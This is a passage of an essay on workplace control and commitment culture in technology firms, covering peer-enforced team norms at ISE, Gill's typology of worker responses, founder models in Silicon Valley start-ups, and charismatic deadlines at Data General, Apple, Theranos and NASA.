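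The consequences of resisting also changed. When a supervisor sets the rules, workers can cover for one another, and someone who gets away with a long break may even gain some admiration. In a team, a long break leaves friends with more work, so the person who took it risks losing their good opinion and probably feels guilty, which is a heavier penalty than a manager's irritation. Appealing to a manager was unlikely to help, because ISE's managers felt obliged to support the teams' decisions.

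Barker reported that the workers mostly did not consider resisting. If so, concertive control had limited what they could think as well as what they could say. But several workers told him that teamwork was stressful and made demands on their identities, so they had objections and were willing to voice them to a visitor. They may have lacked a way to turn those objections into a proposal that their teammates would not take as a lack of commitment.

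Barker's evidence also leaves room for less sinister explanations. A temporary worker who wanted a permanent job had good reason to act committed, whatever he believed. The permanent workers had good reasons to be strict, since their employer was in danger, late boards could lose customers, and one person's habits could unfairly add to everybody else's work. When Barker asked one woman why she kept coming back, she said, "You feel successful when your team is successful." The firm may have moulded her to think this way, but it is also an ordinary thing to say about doing a job well with other people.

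### Why the same control satisfies some workers and distresses others

Workers at other firms have responded to the introduction of teams with cynicism or open revolt. Gill tried to explain the difference by comparing published studies of workplaces that combined normative control with bureaucratic control (formal rules and procedures). He argued that workers' responses depend on two things, both of which he defined from the worker's point of view.

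*Compatibility* is the fit between the controls and the person, including her body, her sense of who she is and her relationships. Controls can fulfil her if they support what she values, but make her suffer if they threaten it. *Coherence* is how far she sees the controls as consistent and directed at the same goal. When coherence is high, she cannot easily satisfy one control while ignoring another. Both vary by degree, but Gill combined their high and low ends into four ideal types.

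| Type | Compatibility | Coherence | Typical response | Gill's main example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementing | High | High | Workers blend the controls with their sense of self and offer commitment | ISE Communications |
| Coexisting | High | Low | Workers cooperate, and push for more of the control they find fulfilling | CokemakingOz, a plant that turned coal into coke |
| Competing | Low | Low | Workers comply on the surface and keep their distance | Nurses at Bolsover Hospital in Britain |
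| Clashing | Low | High | Workers resist openly because they cannot avoid the controls | StitchCo, a British clothing manufacturer |

Gill placed ISE in the complementing type. Belonging to the team gave workers solidarity and pride, so compatibility was high. The written rules rewarded workers for acting on the team's values and punished them for violating those values, so coherence was high too. Workers who resisted would have had to give up something they valued.

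StitchCo is the best comparison because it also introduced teams when it was in trouble. The company had come close to receivership within about two years of its stock-market listing. Under its old system, when a breakdown delayed the line, machinists received their average earnings from the previous eight weeks, so they had little reason to fix it quickly. In the early 1990s, managers put the machinists in mixed-skill teams of six and made part of their pay depend on the team's output. The managers expected this to free the women from degrading work.

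Many of the machinists hated it. They thought of one another as mates, but to earn as much as before, they now had to nag slower friends or work harder to make up for them. One said she preferred the old system because if she had a bad day, "the other girls don't suffer". Machinists took extra breaks and ignored or defied managers, even though this put their wages and friendships at risk. StitchCo then had to bring in more outside supervision to deal with quarrels in the supposedly self-managing teams.

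Both firms made colleagues answerable to one another, and both faced a threat to their survival, so neither fact explains why the outcomes differed. Gill points to who chose the values. ISE's workers had developed theirs together, while StitchCo's managers gave machinists little say and assumed that they would identify with financial indicators. StitchCo also complicates the argument that friendship gives workers too much to lose by resisting, because its machinists resisted partly to protect their friendships from the team system.

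Workers have more freedom when controls are less coherent. At Bolsover Hospital, managers wanted nurses to treat patients as customers, which offended nurses who saw themselves as patients' advocates. Nobody could check every conversation, so the nurses smiled when they had to and made fun of the policy. At CokemakingOz, a manager let a team decide what to do about a worker who had been violent and damaged property, then changed his mind and fired the man himself. The workers stopped work in protest. Gill interprets the stoppage as an attempt to hold the manager to his promise of self-management, which the workers liked.

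The framework is useful for comparing workplaces, but it explains less than it seems to. Gill applied it to cases whose outcomes he already knew, and researchers infer compatibility partly from the satisfaction and resistance that compatibility is supposed to explain. A stronger test would measure how well a new system suited people before anyone saw how they reacted.

A single label for a whole firm can also mislead because, as Gill acknowledges, workers in the same firm may belong in different categories and may move between them over time. He classed ConsultancyCo, the British software company with the culture manager, as clashing. Administrative staff there complained of long hours and low pay, and the company fired a worker who called it dreadful in front of a client. Yet most of the staff who answered the researchers' survey had professed full commitment. ISE was probably just as mixed.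 Joey faced the same rules as everyone else, but they evidently did not suit him and he could not escape them, so his position was closer to clashing than to complementing.

High compatibility does not guarantee that work is harmless. Gill cites a study by Alexandra Michel of highly committed bankers, who felt they had chosen to overwork until, after several years, many of them broke down physically. Engineers at the company Kunda studied also burned out.

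### From circuit boards to software

ISE was one firm, studied mainly by one researcher, and larger comparisons only partly support Barker. In *Working better together*, Crowley, Payne and Kennedy (2014) analysed coded data on 204 work groups. They found evidence that teams empower people and that peers watch and discipline one another. Conflict was central to explaining both why workers consented to these arrangements and why they resisted them.

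*Workplace Teams Not the Key to Determining Worker Behavior* (Ohio State University, 1998) describes a review of 86 book-length workplace studies by the sociologist Randy Hodson and three graduate students. Resistance, such as playing dumb or slowing down, depended on whether a workplace met basic standards, including job security and managers who were not abusive, and not on whether it used teams, an assembly line or some other system. ISE's workers may therefore have resisted little because their jobs were decent. Barker studied only one company, so he could not separate this from the effect of concertive control. However, Hodson could count only the resistance that the original observers had noticed, so he would have missed any that workers kept hidden.

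The kind of work also limits what we can learn from ISE about high-technology firms. ISE made electronics, but its workers assembled circuit boards and had far less bargaining power than software engineers. An assembler at a struggling local manufacturer, especially a temporary worker, may have few other jobs to go to, while engineers whose skills are in demand can leave a team whose rules they dislike. Being able to leave could keep peer control mild, or it could make teams more uniform because only those who agree with the rules stay. We can't tell from ISE which is more likely, or how colleagues influence one another at AI companies, where they share a mission as well as deadlines.

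Attendance and effort at a bench are also easy for colleagues to observe, and ISE's teams could write rules about them. Much of an engineer's work is harder to judge, as in Ouchi's laboratory, so peer control among engineers might focus on the visible parts of the job, whether or not those matter most.

Two studies of software developers suggest that this happens. Khanagha, Volberda and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the dark side of agile teams*, surveyed 97 self-managing software teams at a large telecommunications company. Peer pressure was common, and teams with more of it produced less innovation. The surveys cannot establish cause, since a shortage of ideas may lead a team to put more pressure on its members. A manager who focused on targets seemed to help when peer pressure was high, but could do harm when it was low. So some teams may do better with a manager who gives members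 a standard other than one another's approval.

Annosi and colleagues (2015), in *Social conduct, learning and innovation*, used Barker's ideas to study teams that used Scrum, a popular method of software development. Scrum divides work into "sprints" of one to four weeks. Each day, team members tell one another what they finished yesterday and what they will finish today. They found that this routine and concertive control both contributed to time pressure, which crowded out learning and innovation.

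One developer said that people used to know the product, but now teams just made features. Time spent investigating "without any outcome isn't so popular I guess", the developer said. The developer no longer knew whether there were improvements to propose. The team's daily expectations left little time to learn enough about the product to propose any, although nobody had forbidden proposals.

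## Silicon Valley start-ups: whether a culture of commitment helps a firm

The DEC and ISE cases each cover a single firm, so neither can show whether a company does better when it governs people through commitment. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies compared more than 150 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Starting in 1994, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton asked founders what kind of workplace they had set out to build, then looked at what happened to the firms. Those whose founders had wanted something like a family were the most likely to go public.

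### How the researchers classified founders' plans

Baron, Burton and Hannan began the project by using commercial directories to identify 676 firms that had at least ten employees and were no more than ten years old (*The Road Taken*, 1996). They approached 250 and persuaded 100 to take part, deliberately including more young firms and more large ones than a random sample would have. Most worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology. Other firms joined later.

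Trained students interviewed each founder for about an hour, and also spoke to the current chief executive and the person in charge of staffing. They asked founders whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". About two-thirds could describe one. One founder thought models were a source of failure for start-ups, which had to succeed first and work out their model afterwards.

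The researchers had not settled on categories in advance. When they read the transcripts, they found that founders differed on three main points:

- *Attachment*, or what keeps people at the firm. Some founders relied on love, meaning a sense of belonging to the company, and others on interesting work or on money. One admired Hewlett-Packard because Bill Hewlett, its co-founder, still flipped hamburgers at the company picnic. Another summed up his model as "you work, you get paid."
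- *Coordination and control*, which could come from colleagues and culture, from professional training, from formal procedures or from the boss's direct supervision.
- *Selection*, which could favour skills for an immediate task, long-term potential, or fit with the firm's values and people.

These options allow 36 combinations, but founders' answers clustered in a few, and the researchers eventually named five models. The shares in the table come from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* and cover 167 firms. Almost half the founders had plans that differed from all five models on at least one point.

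| Model | Attachment | Control | Selection | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Colleagues and culture | Skills | 31% |
| Star | Work | Professional training | Potential | 8% |
| Commitment | Love | Colleagues and culture | Fit | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Formal procedures | Skills | 5% |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct supervision | Skills | 3% |

The commitment model is closest to normative control. The engineering model also relies on colleagues to control one another, but it expects people to be loyal to a project, and they may well follow an interesting project to another company. A few founders wanted to combine love and cultural fit with direct control by the boss. The researchers called this an "autocratic cult variant" of commitment, and it resembles the rule of a charismatic founder more than Ouchi's clan.

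This evidence describes only what founders said they wanted. The project did not ask staff whether they felt attached to their firms, so it measured attempts at normative control but not whether they worked. But the founders seem to have acted on their plans. Within their first two years, commitment firms were the most likely to check applicants' backgrounds, run orientation programmes and hold regular social events. They therefore both selected and trained for commitment, two routes that Ouchi had wanted to keep separate. A written mission is evidently a poor guide to whether a firm relies on emotional attachment, because firms on the star model were the most likely to have written a statement of mission or values in those two years, perhaps to attract scientists from outside the valley.

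### What went with the commitment model

MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the commitment model was the best predictor of an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public and a common measure of a start-up's success. The star and engineering models might have seemed best suited to Silicon Valley, since technical talent is so important there.

Burton and O'Reilly (2004), in *Walking the Talk*, used the project's data to distinguish what leaders valued from what firms did, such as training staff and sharing profits with them. Commitment values and commitment practices were each associated with a higher likelihood of an IPO and a lower likelihood of failure, and each tended to strengthen the other's benefit. Burton and O'Reilly suggest that employees judge a practice by why they think managers adopted it. For example, employees may see stock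 options as a generous share of the firm's wealth or as a way to keep them from leaving.

Commitment firms also ended up with fewer managers and administrators per employee than other firms. This fits Ouchi's theory of clans and is probably the clearest sign in the project that shared values can replace supervision, although colleagues may instead have supervised one another.

But 7% of 167 firms is only about a dozen, so the fortunes of two or three companies could noticeably change the result. Burton and O'Reilly's analysis is not an independent check because it uses the same firms. Research on similar practices elsewhere is encouraging but mixed. Burton and O'Reilly cite a study of almost 1,000 American firms that linked such practices to turnover, productivity and financial performance, but they also cite studies that found no improvement.

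### What happened when a firm changed its model

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) compares each founder's plan with the plan that the firm's chief executive described in 1994 or 1995. It counts how many of the three dimensions had changed and relates that count to the share of employees who left each year between 1991 and 1995. Of the 173 firms then in the project, 101 supplied usable figures. On average, these firms lost about 13% of their staff a year.

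The simplest of their equations predicts the square root of a firm's annual turnover, in per cent, as 2.594 plus 0.660 for each dimension that changed. Predicted turnover is therefore 2.594 squared, or about 7%, for a firm that changed nothing, and 4.574 squared, or about 21%, for a firm that changed all three dimensions. That is a difference of about 14 points. Baron and colleagues put it at only about four because they squared the added term on its own.

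The effect hardly shrank when they controlled for the founder's original model, the firm's age, size and industry, its venture capital, whether it had gone public and whether it had replaced its chief executive. A new chief executive made no clear difference to turnover once they controlled for the change of model. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes a similar result for success and growth in market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. Changing the model during a firm's first decade disrupted both more than replacing the founder with an outsider did. A new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate, though share prices grew more slowly for a time.

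Giving up the commitment or star model was especially disruptive. Leaving bureaucracy or autocracy caused little trouble, but moving to either tended to raise turnover. No commitment firm in the sample became a bureaucracy. Most of the founders' commitment plans survived, although in an earlier analysis of only the first 100 firms, the team had found the commitment model less stable than the engineering model.

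The firms could not say who had left, but they reported how long their current staff had been there. For each dimension that changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. Baron and colleagues infer that the "old guard" left. Some may have left because they cared about how the firm worked, since people who were only acting committed could have learned a new act. But employees who never believed in the company might also have left, because the new model lowered their status or because their old skills no longer counted for much.

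The departures could also make it harder for those who remained to think of alternatives. Long-serving staff know which assumptions the firm used to reject and why it once chose differently. Someone hired after the change may see the new arrangement as just how the company works.

Higher turnover also went with slower revenue growth among the 54 firms with complete data. By the researchers' equation, a typical firm with revenue of about $16 million two years later would have had about $13 million if its annual turnover had been ten percentage points higher. Changing a firm's model did not clearly reduce growth apart from its link with turnover.

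Among firms that kept their founder's model, neither the commitment model nor any other had significantly lower turnover than bureaucracy. This surprised the researchers, since engineers in Silicon Valley were known to dislike bureaucracy. They guessed that founders who planned for formal procedures had hired people who could tolerate those procedures. Employees may care more about whether a firm stays the kind they joined than about whether it calls itself a family.

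### Founders did not choose their models at random

When a firm treats its staff as family and then goes public, something else may have made both possible. A founder with a good product and patient investors can afford picnics and long-term training, while one who is running out of money may hire whoever is available immediately. Burton's separate chapter, *The Company They Keep*, examines why founders chose different models.

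Industry clearly affected founders' choice of model. In medical technology and research, 42% chose the star model, compared with under 2% elsewhere, probably because many of them came from universities that already worked that way. The researchers could control for industry, but not for every difference between founders, such as judgment, luck or likeability.

The study also relies on founders' memories. The typical firm was about six years old at the time of the interviews, and a founder whose company was thriving might have remembered the original plan as relying more on affection than it did. Baron and colleagues have a fairly good answer. The founder's remembered plan predicted how many managers and administrators a firm currently had, while the current chief executive's plan did not. If people had been adjusting their accounts to match the present, the chief executive's plan should have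 been the better predictor.

The sample also left out firms that failed before 1994. If commitment firms were more likely than others to fail in their first year or two, this omission would make the commitment model look safer than it was.

The turnover results also leave the direction of cause uncertain. Nobody knew exactly when a firm had changed its model, so it might have changed because people were already leaving. Baron and colleagues found many remarks in the transcripts that changes of culture were divisive, and none about firms changing their culture to reduce turnover. This makes it more plausible that the changes led people to leave, but the researchers call their findings suggestive, not definitive.

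### Strong cultures in stable and volatile markets

Outside the Stanford project, researchers have mostly studied large established companies. Denison, Nieminen and Kotrba (2012) cite a review that found 55 empirical studies of culture and effectiveness, 45 of them from the previous ten years. They see growing evidence that culture directly affects financial performance. They also examined the questionnaires used in such studies and found gaps in the research on their reliability.

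Whether culture appears to help a firm depends largely on what researchers count as culture. Chicago Booth's *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance* summarises a study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in which the values a company proclaims appeared irrelevant to its performance, but companies performed better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. Publicly traded firms were less able to sustain that integrity, so an IPO does not prove that a firm has a healthy culture.

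In 2002, the sociologist Jesper Sørensen asked whether a strong culture makes a firm's results steadier, as distinct from better. *Strong culture, reliable performance*, a short summary of this work, reports that he analysed large, publicly traded firms in 18 markets, using measures such as return on investment and cash flow. Firms with strong cultures performed more reliably in stable conditions, but this benefit weakened in volatile ones. Staff who share norms coordinate easily and do familiar work consistently. The same social control also discourages them from departing from the usual way of working, even when the market changes and the firm needs them to.

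Although high-technology markets change often, Jennifer Chatman and colleagues found in 2014 that agreement on culture helped high-technology firms financially when the culture also prized adaptability. Sørensen had looked at how strong a culture was, and Chatman's team also considered what its members agreed on. If people agree that they should experiment and change course, conforming to the culture means doing so. The two findings are therefore compatible. But a company may prize adaptability partly because it has the talent and money to adapt, and these would help its results anyway.

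### Why a successful culture can miss its own mistakes

Suppose ten engineers each have a 20% chance of noticing that an assumption behind their product is wrong. If they examine it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they think so alike that either all of them notice or none do, the chance is still 20%. Real teams are somewhere in between, but hiring for cultural fit and a long orientation in the company's way of thinking probably move them toward the lower figure.

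A firm can stay profitable for a long time despite all this. When the shared assumption is right, the like-minded team has less to argue about and works faster. Even when it is wrong, the team may prosper as long as customers don't suffer from the mistake or competitors make it too. Mara's ambulance software company, for example, could win contract after contract while believing that delays cause deaths. Nobody could tell from its sales figures whether its hasty releases were sending ambulances to wrong addresses, especially if hospitals seldom traced late arrivals to the software. Good results would also give her colleagues a respectable reason to dismiss anyone who raised the question.

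A norm of adaptability solves only part of this problem. A team can be willing to change its design, schedule or even its whole product without ever reconsidering what the product is for. DEC was inventive, but it was slow to stop letting every group go its own way.

Agreement on values can also make mistakes easier to correct. People who trust one another's motives may take bad news less personally, and once a team with shared goals accepts that something is wrong, it can act without long negotiations. A divided company might notice its problems and still fail to act on them. The studies of culture and performance cannot show how often agreement helps a firm correct mistakes and how often it keeps people from noticing them, because a firm's revenue or share price combines the gains from working smoothly with the losses from unnoticed errors.

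### From forty people to several thousand

The median firm in the turnover study had about 40 employees at the start of a year, and the largest had about 1,660. At a firm of 40, everyone can know the founder and see whether talk of the firm as a family matches how the founder treats people, whereas most staff at a firm of several thousand depend on what managers, documents and older colleagues tell them.

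Growth also changed how the start-ups worked. In *The Road Taken*, Baron and colleagues tracked 25 staffing practices, and larger firms adopted 18 of them significantly faster, including personnel handbooks, newsletters and orientation programmes. A commitment firm that grows may therefore keep its founder's ideals but rely increasingly on formal methods to pass them on. DEC had such a culture with 100,000 people, but it also had in-house culture specialists and a manual, which a start-up of 40 would hardly need.

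Baron and colleagues do not claim that their five models apply outside this group of Silicon Valley firms. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that changing the terms on which people joined drives some of them away, since this does not depend on everyone knowing the founder. The link between commitment and IPOs is harder to extend because it rests on few firms, and because a company with thousands of staff has usually passed the stage at which going public is a useful measure.

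How fast a firm grows may matter as much as its size. Some AI companies have come close to doubling their staff every year. If a firm doubles each year and 13% of its people leave annually, its original employees make up only about 8% of the staff after three years, and the rest know the founder's original plan mainly from stories.

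## Founders and deadlines at Data General, Apple and Theranos

Stories about a founder can lead staff to trust the person more than the plan. Max Weber, from whom Barker borrowed the idea of the iron cage, explained why such personal authority is powerful and why it seldom lasts. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he distinguished three grounds for obeying someone. Under rational authority, people obey because valid rules give someone the right to command. Under traditional authority, they obey because people in that position have always commanded. Under charismatic authority, they obey because they believe in a leader's exceptional personal gifts.

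### Why charisma needs proof

A department head keeps her authority when a project fails because that authority belongs to her post, but a charismatic leader has to keep succeeding. Weber had in mind prophets, who had to work miracles, and warlords, who had to win battles. If they failed for long, they lost their followers. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charisma comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism, and that Weber also saw it this way. If so, a leader's hold over staff depends on what the staff will accept as proof of charisma.

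A technology founder has difficulty proving she is right because the product that would prove it does not exist yet. With a deadline, she can promise proof by a known date, which gives staff a reason to set their doubts aside until then. Prototypes, demonstrations and new investors can serve as smaller proofs along the way. A deadline also supports an urgency narrative, a story that time is short and the stakes are high, which justifies unusual effort or fewer checks.

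As an organisation grows, its members want careers that don't depend on one person's next success, and someone eventually has to take over from the leader. Rules, offices and training gradually replace the leader's charisma, a process Weber called routinisation. In *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, Barisione points to passages where Weber let charisma attach to more than the person, so a firm can try to preserve some of it. Apple tried this in 2008 by setting up an internal school, Apple University, to teach managers how Steve Jobs and his colleagues made decisions.

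### Signing up at Data General

In 1978 the computer maker Data General had no machine that could compete with the VAX, DEC's successful new minicomputer. *Flying Upside Down* (Kidder, 1981) describes how Tom West set out to build one with about thirty engineers in the basement of the company's Massachusetts headquarters. The company had already given the job to a larger team in North Carolina, so West got permission by presenting his machine, Eagle, as modest insurance in case that team failed. But he told the engineers he wanted to recruit that the company needed Eagle desperately and that building it would make them heroes.

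West hired about a dozen new graduates. They were fairly cheap, and he liked another engineer's remark that beginners do not know what is supposed to be impossible. Engineers joined the project by "signing up", which in West's group meant promising to do whatever success required and to give up time with family and friends. A casual "Yeah, I'll do that" was enough to commit someone, and only veterans knew what it might involve. Carl Alsing, the chief recruiter, compared the process to recruiting for a suicide mission. He warned candidates about the long hours, told them the group took only the best, and then let them in.

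At a meeting in the autumn of 1978, senior managers told the recruits that Eagle was already late and had to be ready by April, in six months. But West had promised his bosses that date himself. Kidder reports that West's method was to pick the earliest date that nobody could prove the team would miss. Communications of the ACM's *The Immortal Soul of an Old Machine* adds that he had to promise the whole computer within a year to get the project approved. When the North Carolina team fell behind, West believed his bosses were telling him that everyone now depended on April. Alsing thought this might just be the message West had decided to receive. He saw "crazy scheduling" as a game people play on themselves, because he thought a team that promised a machine in a year without taking the date seriously would take three.

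The engineers then imposed tighter deadlines on themselves. Dave Epstein's manager asked him how long a crucial circuit would take, scoffed at his answer of two months and got him to agree to six weeks. When the work went well, Epstein cheerfully told the manager it would take only four. Back in his cubicle, he realised he had just signed up for four weeks, though he said afterwards that he didn't think he was complaining.

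Data General treated doubters differently depending on who they were. Steve Wallach, a senior engineer, called the design "a wart on a wart on a wart", but West needed him and coaxed and threatened him until he joined. Wallach became the machine's chief architect and came to like it. A less prominent newcomer thought he could solve his design problems properly if his managers gave him time, but they kept telling him there was none. Recruiters turned away one applicant who listed "family life" as his main pastime, because they took it as a sign that he did not want to sign up. *The Soul of a New Machine* made famous the story of another engineer, who quit and left a note on his terminal. He wrote that he was going to a commune in Vermont and would deal with "no unit of time shorter than a season".

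April passed and the company survived. The project ran until early 1980, according to *The Hardy Boys and the Microkids Make a Computer* (Florman, 1981). Eagle was later than the team had promised but, in the view of Communications of the ACM, earlier than Data General could reasonably have expected. Eagle and its successors sustained the company for years. The engineers received no bonuses or stock options. West's authority had rested on this one project and ended with it. He moved to a marketing job in Japan, and several key members of the team left the company.

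The engineers had not expected to get rich. They called their reward "pinball", because the prize for winning was another game. A senior engineer learned from a discarded pay slip that a unionised technician earned twice as much as he did, thanks to overtime. His supervisor burned the slip so that the rest of the team would not see it, evidently doubting that pinball would satisfy them if they knew.

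Communications of the ACM suggests that Kidder may have romanticised the engineers' motives. It also identifies his editor as West's former college roommate, and Kidder recalls in an interview in The Chip Letter's *The Soul of an Old Machine* that the editor sent him to see West. When *Wired* traced the engineers twenty years later, most held senior positions at start-ups, and some had become rich. Signing up may therefore have been a reasonable career move for a young engineer who could bear the hours, even though little of the reward came from Data General.

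### The Macintosh and the reality distortion field

At Apple, Bud Tribble described Steve Jobs's effect on schedules as a "reality distortion field", a term from *Star Trek*. Andy Hertzfeld joined the Macintosh project in February 1981 as its second programmer. In O'Reilly's *Reality Distortion Field*, he recalls that Tribble, his manager, showed him an official schedule under which the software would ship in about ten months. Hertzfeld thought this was crazy, and Tribble agreed, but Jobs insisted on the date. Tribble explained that Jobs could convince people of almost anything while he was in the room, and that the effect wore off after he left.

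Jef Raskin, who had started the project, later noted in *The Genesis and History of the Macintosh Project* (1981) that the release was originally planned for late 1982, about a year later than on Tribble's schedule. Apple launched the computer in January 1984, after almost three years rather than Hertzfeld's ten months.

The programmers risked little by doubting the date, since they could joke about it and keep working. The team even gave an annual award to the person who had best stood up to Jobs. But Jobs could be brutal about people's work, and challenging his control was riskier. Raskin complained about him to Apple's president, lost the project to him and soon left the company.

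According to Cult of Mac, Jobs also used his "reality distortion field" to persuade people to stay at Apple when they wanted to quit. Burrell Smith, who designed the Macintosh's main circuit board, planned to defeat it by urinating on Jobs's desk, because he thought Jobs could have no answer to that. Smith plainly knew about Jobs's influence but still didn't trust himself to resist it in person.

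The Macintosh worked, and its graphical screen and mouse influenced almost every later personal computer. But it had too little memory, and sales fell sharply after a strong start. Jobs lost a struggle for control of Apple and left in 1985. His team had built an unusually good computer, as he had said it could, though the doubters were right about the schedule. People later remembered his success better than the deadlines he had missed.

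### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, after leaving Stanford University at 19. The company claimed it could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Most of what outsiders know about life there comes from John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company in 2015, and from testimony at the later criminal trials. Carreyrou relied heavily on former employees who had become alarmed, so readers probably learn less from his account about those who were content.

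In *Bad Blood* (2018), Carreyrou reports that Holmes told staff that their device was the most important thing humanity had ever built, and that anyone who did not believe this should leave. Nothing recorded at Data General comes close to this demand for belief. West wanted engineers who would work as if Eagle could succeed, and he put up with their rude remarks about it.

Holmes created the main deadline by promising the tests to Walgreens, a pharmacy chain. After long delays, Theranos began serving Walgreens customers in September 2013, but its own device could handle only a small share of the tests it offered. Its laboratory ran most of the others on commercial machines, some of which it had modified to take tiny samples.

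Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two recent graduates who worked with the device, saw it repeatedly fail quality checks and saw colleagues discard inconvenient readings as outliers. When Shultz wrote to Holmes about this in 2014, the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, sent a reply belittling Shultz's understanding of statistics. Shultz and Cheung both resigned. Lawyers for Theranos later threatened each of them with legal action, even though Shultz's grandfather sat on the company's board. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs, which few junior employees could have afforded.

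Cheung wrote to federal regulators, whose inspectors found that the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos voided two years of results from its device in 2016 and closed in 2018. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients.

### How an ordinary task becomes part of a mission

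A founder's grand claims affect daily work only if staff can connect them to their own tasks. In another of Hertzfeld's stories, Jobs wanted a programmer to make the Macintosh start ten seconds faster. He argued that with five million people using the machine every day, this would save dozens of lifetimes a year. The actual saving would be about 580 years, or roughly eight lifetimes, but a programmer might well stay late to achieve even that.

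In *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, Carton (2018) studied how leaders made this connection at NASA in the 1960s. The title comes from a janitor's supposed reply to President Kennedy, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review calls apocryphal. Carton searched archived documents, interviews and recordings for what leaders said about NASA's goals and how employees described their work. He found four steps, which he credits mainly to Kennedy.

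| What leaders did | How they did it at NASA | How it affected staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the ultimate aims to one | Kennedy chose advancing science over two other founding aims | People in different jobs saw themselves as part of one effort |
| Replaced the abstract aim with a concrete goal | A man on the Moon before 1970 | The goal felt close, but at first hardly possible |
| Named a few milestones | The Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes | The goal began to look reachable |
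| Tied the goal back to the ideal | Kennedy spoke as if knowledge and peace were waiting on the Moon | Reaching the Moon came to stand for advancing science |

Carton describes five stages in how employees' thinking changed. An electrical engineer first feels that the Moon is near, then sees the stepping stones that lead there, and then sees what her own circuits contribute. In the fourth stage she thinks of her work as putting a man on the Moon, and in the fifth as advancing science, though her duties have hardly changed. Too many milestones hid the goal. Neil Armstrong recalled that there were thousands of small steps, and that people who concentrated on them did not think much about the end.

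Kennedy died in 1963, but employees still credited him years later with connecting their work to the Moon. In 1967 Owen Maynard, the chief of mission operations, put six new milestones on blackboards around the Houston headquarters. Kennedy's deadline kept its force after his death, which makes it a successful example of routinisation.

Carton acknowledges that the evidence is biased. NASA reached the Moon, so employees with bad experiences are hard to find, and many of the others spoke after the landing, when it was easy to feel that every task had led to it. Carton also relied on employees' own explanations of what had inspired them, and a secretary may sincerely credit a famous speech even if good colleagues and secure employment mattered just as much.

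Kennedy's private view was also less lofty. strategy+business' *A goal isn't a mission* describes a recorded argument in November 1962 between Kennedy and NASA's administrator, James Webb, about the agency's mission. Kennedy, who was considering whether he could bring the Moon landing forward, tells Webb that he is "not that interested in space" and that the point is to beat the Soviet Union. Staff who thought they were advancing science were right, but that purpose mattered much less to Kennedy.

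Once a person sees her task as the mission, stopping the task can feel like giving up on the mission. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too caught up in the schedule and that none of them had stood up and said to stop. Carton's four steps do not require the goal to be achievable or the work to be safe. Holmes also offered a single aim, a concrete device and a noble meaning for both.

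### How urgency sustains itself

Talk of a mission cannot explain why some teams, including those that make office equipment, are always in a hurry. In *The Time Famine*, Perlow (1999) objected to admiring accounts such as Kidder's, arguing that the heroics they celebrate cause many of the crises. She spent nine months with 17 people who wrote the software for a colour laser printer at a large company she called Ditto. Its engineers usually took three to five years to develop a product, but they had nine months for this one. One manager said the whole division would fold if they failed.

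Perlow traced a cycle that began with this pressure. In one case, a senior manager asked for a demonstration on Monday. An engineer who had planned to finish her main task by noon put it aside and interrupted a colleague so they could prepare. She worked over the weekend but still did not finish the task, so it became a crisis the following week, when only a rushed job was possible.

Managers seldom attended to a problem before it became a crisis. Another engineer asked in September for a $5,000 telephone help line for unfamiliar software. Managers refused until December, by which time she had spent four months solving most of the problems herself.

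Managers did reward engineers who stepped in during emergencies. In the confidential ranking that determined pay rises, they noted that the top two engineers worked 80 to 100 hours a week. They told the one engineer with experience of the new technology to help his colleagues in his own time. An engineer who wanted to do well therefore had good reason to look busy in an emergency and to interrupt anyone who could help. *Time as symbolic currency in knowledge work* (Jemielniak, 2009) similarly describes hours in software work as a currency with symbolic value.

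The cycle also discouraged people from questioning deadlines. A manager once asked an engineer to come in early so that a release would be ready by half past eight. The engineer thought this would take a miracle but agreed anyway, and the release was ready at about half past eleven. The manager had heard no objection and may have seen the delay as bad luck. Another engineer told Perlow that he never disagreed when he first got a request, although he sometimes complained later.

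Engineers kept logs of their days and judged 96% of their interactions helpful to somebody but only 10% urgent. Perlow and the engineers therefore tried "quiet time", when nobody was to interrupt anyone else. In the first phase, quiet time lasted until noon on three days a week. In the second, people could interact only between eleven and three, five days a week. The third phase repeated the first. The share of engineers who rated their productivity as above average was 59% in the first phase, 41% in the second and 65% in the third. The printer launched on time, only the second product in the division's history to do so, and the vice president credited the experiment.

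These results are encouraging but fragile. In a group of 17, the three percentages represent ten, seven and eleven people, so the apparent improvement between the first and third phases is one person. Participants rated themselves, and there was no comparison group. Six months after the launch, quiet time had mostly disappeared. When the next product fell behind, managers tried to revive quiet time, but engineers said they had no incentive to keep to it. Managers did continue to check on people less often. Perlow concluded that a new timetable could not last while the firm kept rewarding heroics.

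Employers, too, may be only part of the explanation. Evans, Kunda and Barley (2004) studied technical contractors, who could in principle choose their own hours, and found that markets constrained their time more than organisations did. Some of Ditto's engineers might therefore have worked just as hard without a manager to impress.

### Telling real urgency from manufactured urgency

The most useful test of a deadline is whether missing it by a month would cause a loss even if nobody in the firm had ever announced the date. A spacecraft bound for Mars that misses its launch window must wait about two years for the next one, whatever its engineers believe. Apple missed Jobs's first date for the Macintosh without any comparable loss.

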